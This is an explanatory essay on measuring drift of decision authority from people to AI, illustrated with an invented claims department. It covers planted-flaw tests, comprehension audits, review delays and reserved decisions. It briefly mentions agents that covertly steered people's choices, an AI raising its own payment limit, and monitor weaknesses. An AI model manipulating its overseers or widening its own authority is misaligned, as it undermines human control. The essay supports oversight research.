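The hypothetical insurer might reserve three decisions for people: refusing a claim on suspicion of fraud, settling an injury for more than $50,000, and changing the AI's own payment limit. The last matters most, because an AI that could raise its own limit could also widen its authority in other ways. The list also helps to distinguish drift from deliberate delegation. If managers decide to let the AI refuse suspicious claims, they have to cross that item off, which leaves a record of who made the change and when.

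However, a person who approves the AI's proposal without thinking commits no breach. Pistillo and colleagues therefore also want companies to plant flawed proposals for decisions reserved for people and report how many people override. They cite a trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option their AI agent was covertly favouring. The agents' influence depends on how often people would have chosen the same option without them.

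Planting flaws works much less well for rare decisions than for insurance claims. Suppose a company plants five flawed proposals a year among its decisions on training runs, and executives override four. Their true override rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 28% to 99%. The company would learn more by examining a few real decisions closely, including what evidence the executives had that didn't come from an agent.

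Another proposed measure is the amount of computing power that agents may use on experiments without asking. This can give early warning because somebody has to raise the limit before agents can do more alone. For the invented department, the equivalent would be the total sum the AI may pay out in a week. Even with a limit of $500 per claim, an AI that pays 300 claims a week at an average of $300 each is spending $90,000 a week.

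Pistillo and colleagues also propose measuring how long people take to deal with a problem:

> time to review and patch = time until software flags it + time until a person looks + time until the person fixes it

In an incident OpenAI disclosed, monitoring software flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but it took another two and a half hours to stop the run. About nine-tenths of the delay came after the review began.

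A surge of flags can greatly lengthen the delay in reviewing them. If an incident produced 5,000 flags and staff could review only 50 a week, the backlog would take almost two years to clear. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that governments treat a lengthening delay as an alarm. A lengthening delay is a good sign of overload, but a company could shorten the delay by letting AI resolve the flags, which would be further delegation. The researchers recommend separately reporting the flags that AI resolves.

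### Testing what people understand

People can only control work they understand, and an organisation can test understanding directly. In a comprehension audit, the main proposal by Bodkin and colleagues, an auditor picks a piece of research and questions the people responsible for it:

1. The auditor studies the work without telling the team, then calls a meeting at short notice so that there is little time to cram.
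2. In a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, the team explains the design, how the code behaves, what the results were and why they made the main choices. They may use AI to find and display files, but not to produce answers.
3. The auditor grades what the team understood when they approved the work. For each important aspect, at least one person has to know the answer.
4. If the team fails, the company pauses any release that depends on the work until the team has closed the gap. Repeated failures lead to stricter measures, such as suspending the unit's right to release anything.

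Unlike most proposals, this one has a trigger level built in. A random sample can also detect a widespread problem quite cheaply:

> chance of finding at least one failure = 1 − (1 − failure rate)^(number of audits)

If teams would fail on a quarter of their work, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If they would fail on only 5% of it, the same 17 audits have a 58% chance, and reaching 99% would take 90 audits. Audits are therefore much better at detecting a collapse in understanding than an early decline. Bodkin and colleagues suggest that auditors also look for earlier signs in records of how people work with agents, such as how specific their instructions are and how long they inspect the output. They accept that these signs have no clear threshold and that steady numbers don't prove good understanding.

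No company has piloted the audits, the grading rules are still immature, and each audit needs an expert with deep access. An insurer could try a much lighter version, in which a senior colleague picks ten settled claims a month and asks the handler why each amount was right. A handler who answered only that the system suggested it would fail.

Understanding also depends on practice. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the loss of skills that worried some of Anthropic's engineers is a general effect of overseeing AI. In 1983, Bainbridge made a similar argument about earlier machines. The 2026 paper is a position paper that draws on many studies, but it doesn't measure how fast skills fade in jobs like claims handling.

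*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes that reviewers regularly practise without AI, and that the organisation tests how many planted faults they catch unaided. It also suggests having reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI's recommendation. If a reviewer writes down $9,000 and then approves the AI's figure of $7,000, the organisation has a record of the AI's influence that the approval alone wouldn't provide.

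### When less use means more delegation

*Adoption Telemetry* (Young, 2026) proposes sorting users of a workplace AI tool into five stages, from people who have access but have never tried it to people who use it continuously. Software assigns the stages from usage records. To reach the fourth stage, for example, someone must have used the tool in at least six different weeks, with 12 or more turns in at least 60% of sessions and a success rate of at least 55%.

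In its only test so far, the method correctly identified six artificial groups of users, one healthy and five with different kinds of failure. But Young acknowledges developing the artificial failures and the thresholds together, so the test shows only that software can calculate the stages.

The assumption that a person starts each interaction is the bigger problem for tracking delegation. Suppose the invented handlers send the AI 1,000 requests a week, and the department then sets it up to process small claims as they arrive. Requests drop to 300. Because this is less than 40% of the earlier level, the software could report that people are abandoning the tool and recommend that leaders promote it more, even though the AI would have more authority than before. Young acknowledges that the method can't distinguish successful delegation from abandonment and excludes systems that run without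 a person starting them.

Young also outlines an extension that would record whether each piece of the AI's work went through without review, was accepted after review, was overridden, was passed to a person by the AI, or was abandoned. A group of users is rubber-stamping when much of the AI's work is completed without anyone stepping in and reviews become rarer. The current version would rate such a group very favourably. However, the same pattern may be healthy if the system is meant to run alone, so the records have to include what the organisation intended.

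Young has not implemented this extension, partly because many systems don't link an AI's output to what a person later did with it. The *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) shows one way to make this link, using the example of a claims department. Each AI draft gets an identifier that stays with the claim, and a reviewer who edits the draft marks whether the underlying decision is still the same. If handlers edit 30% of drafts but change the decision in only 1%, a log that records only edits would make them look far more independent of the AI than they are.

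### Eleven indicators compared

The table applies the five tests to the measures an organisation is most likely to have or could set up. The ratings are judgements based on the evidence so far.

| Indicator | Moves early? | Separates drift from deliberate delegation? | Easy to collect? | Hard to game? | Clear trigger level? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usage volume | Sometimes | No | Yes | No | No |
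| Breadth | Sometimes | No | Yes, with a classifier | Partly | Only for new kinds of task |
| Task size | Sometimes | No | Only as an estimate | No, because staff can split tasks | No |
| Automation share | Unclear | No | Yes, with a classifier | No | No |
| Decision share | No, it measures the shift itself | Yes, alongside the written rules | No | Partly | No |
| Permissions | Yes for delegation, no for drift | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes, any unapproved change |
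| Approval rate | No | No | Yes | No | Only if the AI's error rate is known |
| Review time | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Seeded-flaw results | Partly | Yes, alongside the written rules | With effort | Mostly | The organisation can set one |
| Breaches of reserved decisions | No | Partly | Yes, with a list and logs | Partly | Yes, a single breach |
| Ability to work without the AI | Partly | No | With effort | Mostly | Existing job standards can serve |

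None of the indicators passes every test, and the easiest to collect are mostly the least informative. Breadth is more useful than its row suggests if someone reviews each new kind of task as it appears. For example, a manager should hear about it the first time a handler asks the AI which claimants seem dishonest, even if the breadth figure barely changes.

The approval rate is more useful when the organisation knows how often the AI is wrong. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a reviewer who never overrides a machine with a known error rate above zero isn't reviewing. If a careful second look finds flaws in 3% of proposals but handlers reject only 0.2%, the handlers are letting most flawed proposals through. But *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that a high correction rate doesn't necessarily mean good oversight, and recommends reviewing individual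 cases as well.

The same paper gives a reason not to rely on complaints from the people affected, who may stay silent because they fear the consequences or don't know how to object. Complaints to a department might also fall after it introduces AI because its decisions improved or because it made the complaints form harder to find.

Losing the ability to work without the AI is a late sign of drift, but an early sign that bad changes will be harder to reverse. The department can reverse a bad change within days if handlers can still value a claim themselves, but otherwise it would have to retrain them first.

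### Four quarters in the claims department

The invented department's second year shows how the indicators could work together. During that year, the AI proposes settlements but doesn't yet pay anything by itself, and the written rule that a handler decides every claim stays unchanged.

The department settles 20,000 claims a quarter. It plants a known error in one of every 40 AI proposals and keeps this proportion constant because people tend to miss more errors when errors are rare.

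| Invented figures | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settlements that start from an AI proposal | 20% | 45% | 70% | 80% |
| Average review time per proposal | 6 minutes | 4 minutes | 2 minutes | 1 minute |
| Planted flaws caught | 75% | 72% | 55% | 35% |
| Total review time | 400 hours | 600 hours | 467 hours | 267 hours |

In the second quarter, the share of settlements that start from an AI proposal more than doubles, the earliest and largest change in any indicator. This increase alone doesn't show drift, since managers may have planned the expansion and handlers may be checking every proposal. The first sign of a possible problem is that review time per proposal falls by a third. Total review time would give false reassurance, since it rises by half only because there are more proposals to review.

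Reviews may be shorter on average because the additional proposals are simpler. If the original 4,000 proposals still get six minutes each, the 5,000 additional ones get 2.4 minutes each, which might be enough if they concern cracked windscreens. The planted flaws support this explanation, since the three-point drop in the share caught is well within what chance would produce with 100 planted flaws in the first quarter and 225 in the second. Comparing review times for the same type of claim would test it further.

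By the third quarter, easier claims can no longer plausibly explain the shorter reviews. If the original 4,000 proposals still got six minutes each, only 24 seconds would remain for each of the other 10,000. Handlers now catch 55% of the planted flaws, a drop far too large to be chance. This confirms that checking has weakened, and because the rule hasn't changed, the weakening is strong evidence of drift.

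To confirm this more directly, the department could have handlers value 100 claims before they see the AI's figure, and compare the results with 100 similar claims where they see it first. If their own figure differed from the AI's by more than 10% in 25 of the first group, but their final decision differed by that much in only three of the second, seeing the AI's figure first would have changed about 22 settlements in 100.

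**Fourth quarter.** A rough calculation shows how far authority has moved:

> unchecked AI share = share of settlements that start from an AI proposal × share of planted flaws missed

The share of settlements in which the AI proposes an amount and the handler would probably not notice if it were wrong rises from 5% in the first quarter to 13%, 32% and finally 52%. This estimate assumes that handlers catch real errors about as often as planted ones.

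If 3% of the AI's proposals contain a real flaw, the department accepted about 30 flawed settlements in the first quarter and about 312 in the fourth. The total grew more than tenfold because the number of proposals quadrupled and the share of flaws that handlers missed rose to 2.6 times its earlier level. Yet if handlers rejected only flawed proposals, the approval rate would have risen only from 97.8% to about 99%, which few managers would notice.

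*AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) predicts that in organisations that make AI easier to deploy without setting firmer limits on what it may decide, a growing share of decisions will originate with machines and substantive human intervention will decline. The paper is theoretical, so how often real organisations follow this path is an open question.

### Nobody knows where to set the alarm

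No research establishes how far indicators such as review time or the share of flaws caught can fall before the decline becomes dangerous. Young says the thresholds in *Adoption Telemetry* are only proposals, and Bodkin and colleagues say the same of their early signs of inattention. An arbitrary threshold can do harm by raising so many false alarms that people ignore it, or by making everything just above it look safe.

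This is a good reason not to copy another organisation's numbers, but an organisation can often derive its own from costs. In the third quarter, reviewing each proposal for four minutes again instead of two would take the invented department 467 extra hours, or about $23,300 at $50 an hour. If handlers again caught 72% of flaws instead of 55%, they would find about 71 more of the 420 real ones. The extra time would be worth it if an undetected flaw costs more than about $330 on average.

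The calculation assumes that the shorter reviews caused the decline, which the department could test by giving some handlers more time. It also leaves out harm to claimants that never appears in the insurer's accounts, such as an underpayment that nobody contests.

For reserved decisions, the threshold can be a single case. Where neither approach works, a company can at least commit to investigating any large departure from its own past figures. A false alarm then means a few days' work, so the threshold doesn't have to be exact.

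### Reviewers may suspect a test

Tests with planted flaws may overstate how much reviewers catch in real conditions, because people check more carefully when they think they are being tested. Pistillo and colleagues expect this overstatement, and *Counting the Bandages* (2026) makes the same point.

Handlers know that tests take place, which makes high scores much harder to trust than low ones. If they catch only 35% of planted flaws, their everyday checking is probably worse, but a score of 90% may overstate how well they usually check. US regulators accept this limitation in other fields. The Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' X-ray displays, and clinical laboratories have to process samples whose true results only the tester knows.

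A bigger danger is that handlers learn to recognise planted files. The share of planted flaws caught could then rise while real checking got worse. The department could guard against this by comparing the planted flaws with real ones that later audits uncover. That isn't always possible, because there may be no real flaws to compare, as in *Counting the Bandages*, where the AI made no natural errors in 140 documents.

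In the same experiment, reviewers looked up a line exposing a wrong figure in 20 reviews, all of which led to a correction. All 16 missed errors came from reviews where they never looked. If handlers behave similarly, the claims software could also provide evidence by recording whether they opened the document that would reveal a mistake, such as the policy schedule. It could do this for every claim, without planted flaws. Once handlers knew about the recording, some might open the document without reading it, so the department would still need to plant flaws occasionally.

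Testing may also improve the work it measures. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and deferred less to automation. This effect is useful for an insurer that wants better checking, but it makes the results harder to interpret. If the department tested only one team, it would learn little about the others from the results.

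### Surveillance of staff

Logging how long each person spends on each file could amount to surveillance. Chan and colleagues warn that software for tracking researchers' time may raise privacy concerns. Young argues that scoring individuals would destroy the trust that honest data depends on, and so analyses only groups.

Another reason not to score individuals is that each person receives too few planted flaws for a reliable score. In the third quarter, the invented department plants 350 flaws among 40 staff, or about nine each. A careful handler who catches 75% of flaws in the long run would have about a one-in-six chance of catching five or fewer out of nine. A manager who reprimanded everyone with such a score would punish many good handlers for bad luck.

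Group averages can hide serious problems, though. If 30 handlers catch 75% of flaws and ten catch 15%, the average is 60%, and the department might send everyone on a course when only a quarter of its staff need help. Young's minimum group size of 50 would rule out measuring this department of 40. A reasonable compromise would be to publish how widely results vary without naming anyone, and to pool several quarters' results before looking more closely.

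If a handler has one minute per file, a missed flaw reflects the workload more than the handler. Bodkin and colleagues want failed audits to affect the organisation's releases, but not anyone's performance review. Staff who expect punishment also have more reason to game the measure, for example by leaving a file open over lunch to increase their recorded review time.

### The AI may decide better

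If the AI makes hardly any flaws, it might not matter that handlers catch fewer of them. Requiring handlers to spend six minutes on each proposal would then waste their time, and they might replace good decisions with worse ones. Organisations could also use a warning indicator as an excuse to protect human control for its own sake.

This objection is partly right, because a warning that real authority has moved doesn't show that it should move back. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) proposes that organisations continually adjust how much authority AI has as they learn how well it performs. It also warns against relying on the AI's stated confidence, since an overconfident system would gain more authority than it deserves. Under such a policy, managers may well give AI more authority based on evidence of its performance.

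*Counting the Bandages* provides a simple rule for how much evidence they need before they drop human review:

> number of error-free audits needed ≈ 3 ÷ acceptable error rate

If the invented department can accept errors in 1% of windscreen claims, it needs about 300 audited claims in a row without an error, because a run that long would happen only about 5% of the time if the true error rate were 1%. The 140 clean documents in the paper's experiment suggest an error rate below 2.1%, though this is generous because many of them used the same source material. Given the low stakes in that experiment, the paper concludes that review could have been skipped, but only because someone had kept count.

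After counting 300 correct windscreen settlements in a row, managers can openly change the rule from "a handler decides every claim" to "the AI decides windscreen claims". This works much less well for tasks that need more judgment, such as settling a back injury claim, because there may be no agreed way to tell which settlements are correct.

The evidence also goes out of date. A new model may make different mistakes, and newer cars have windscreens with built-in cameras that need recalibrating after a repair. The department would have to start counting again in either case, and it would need some handlers who can still tell whether the AI got the price right.
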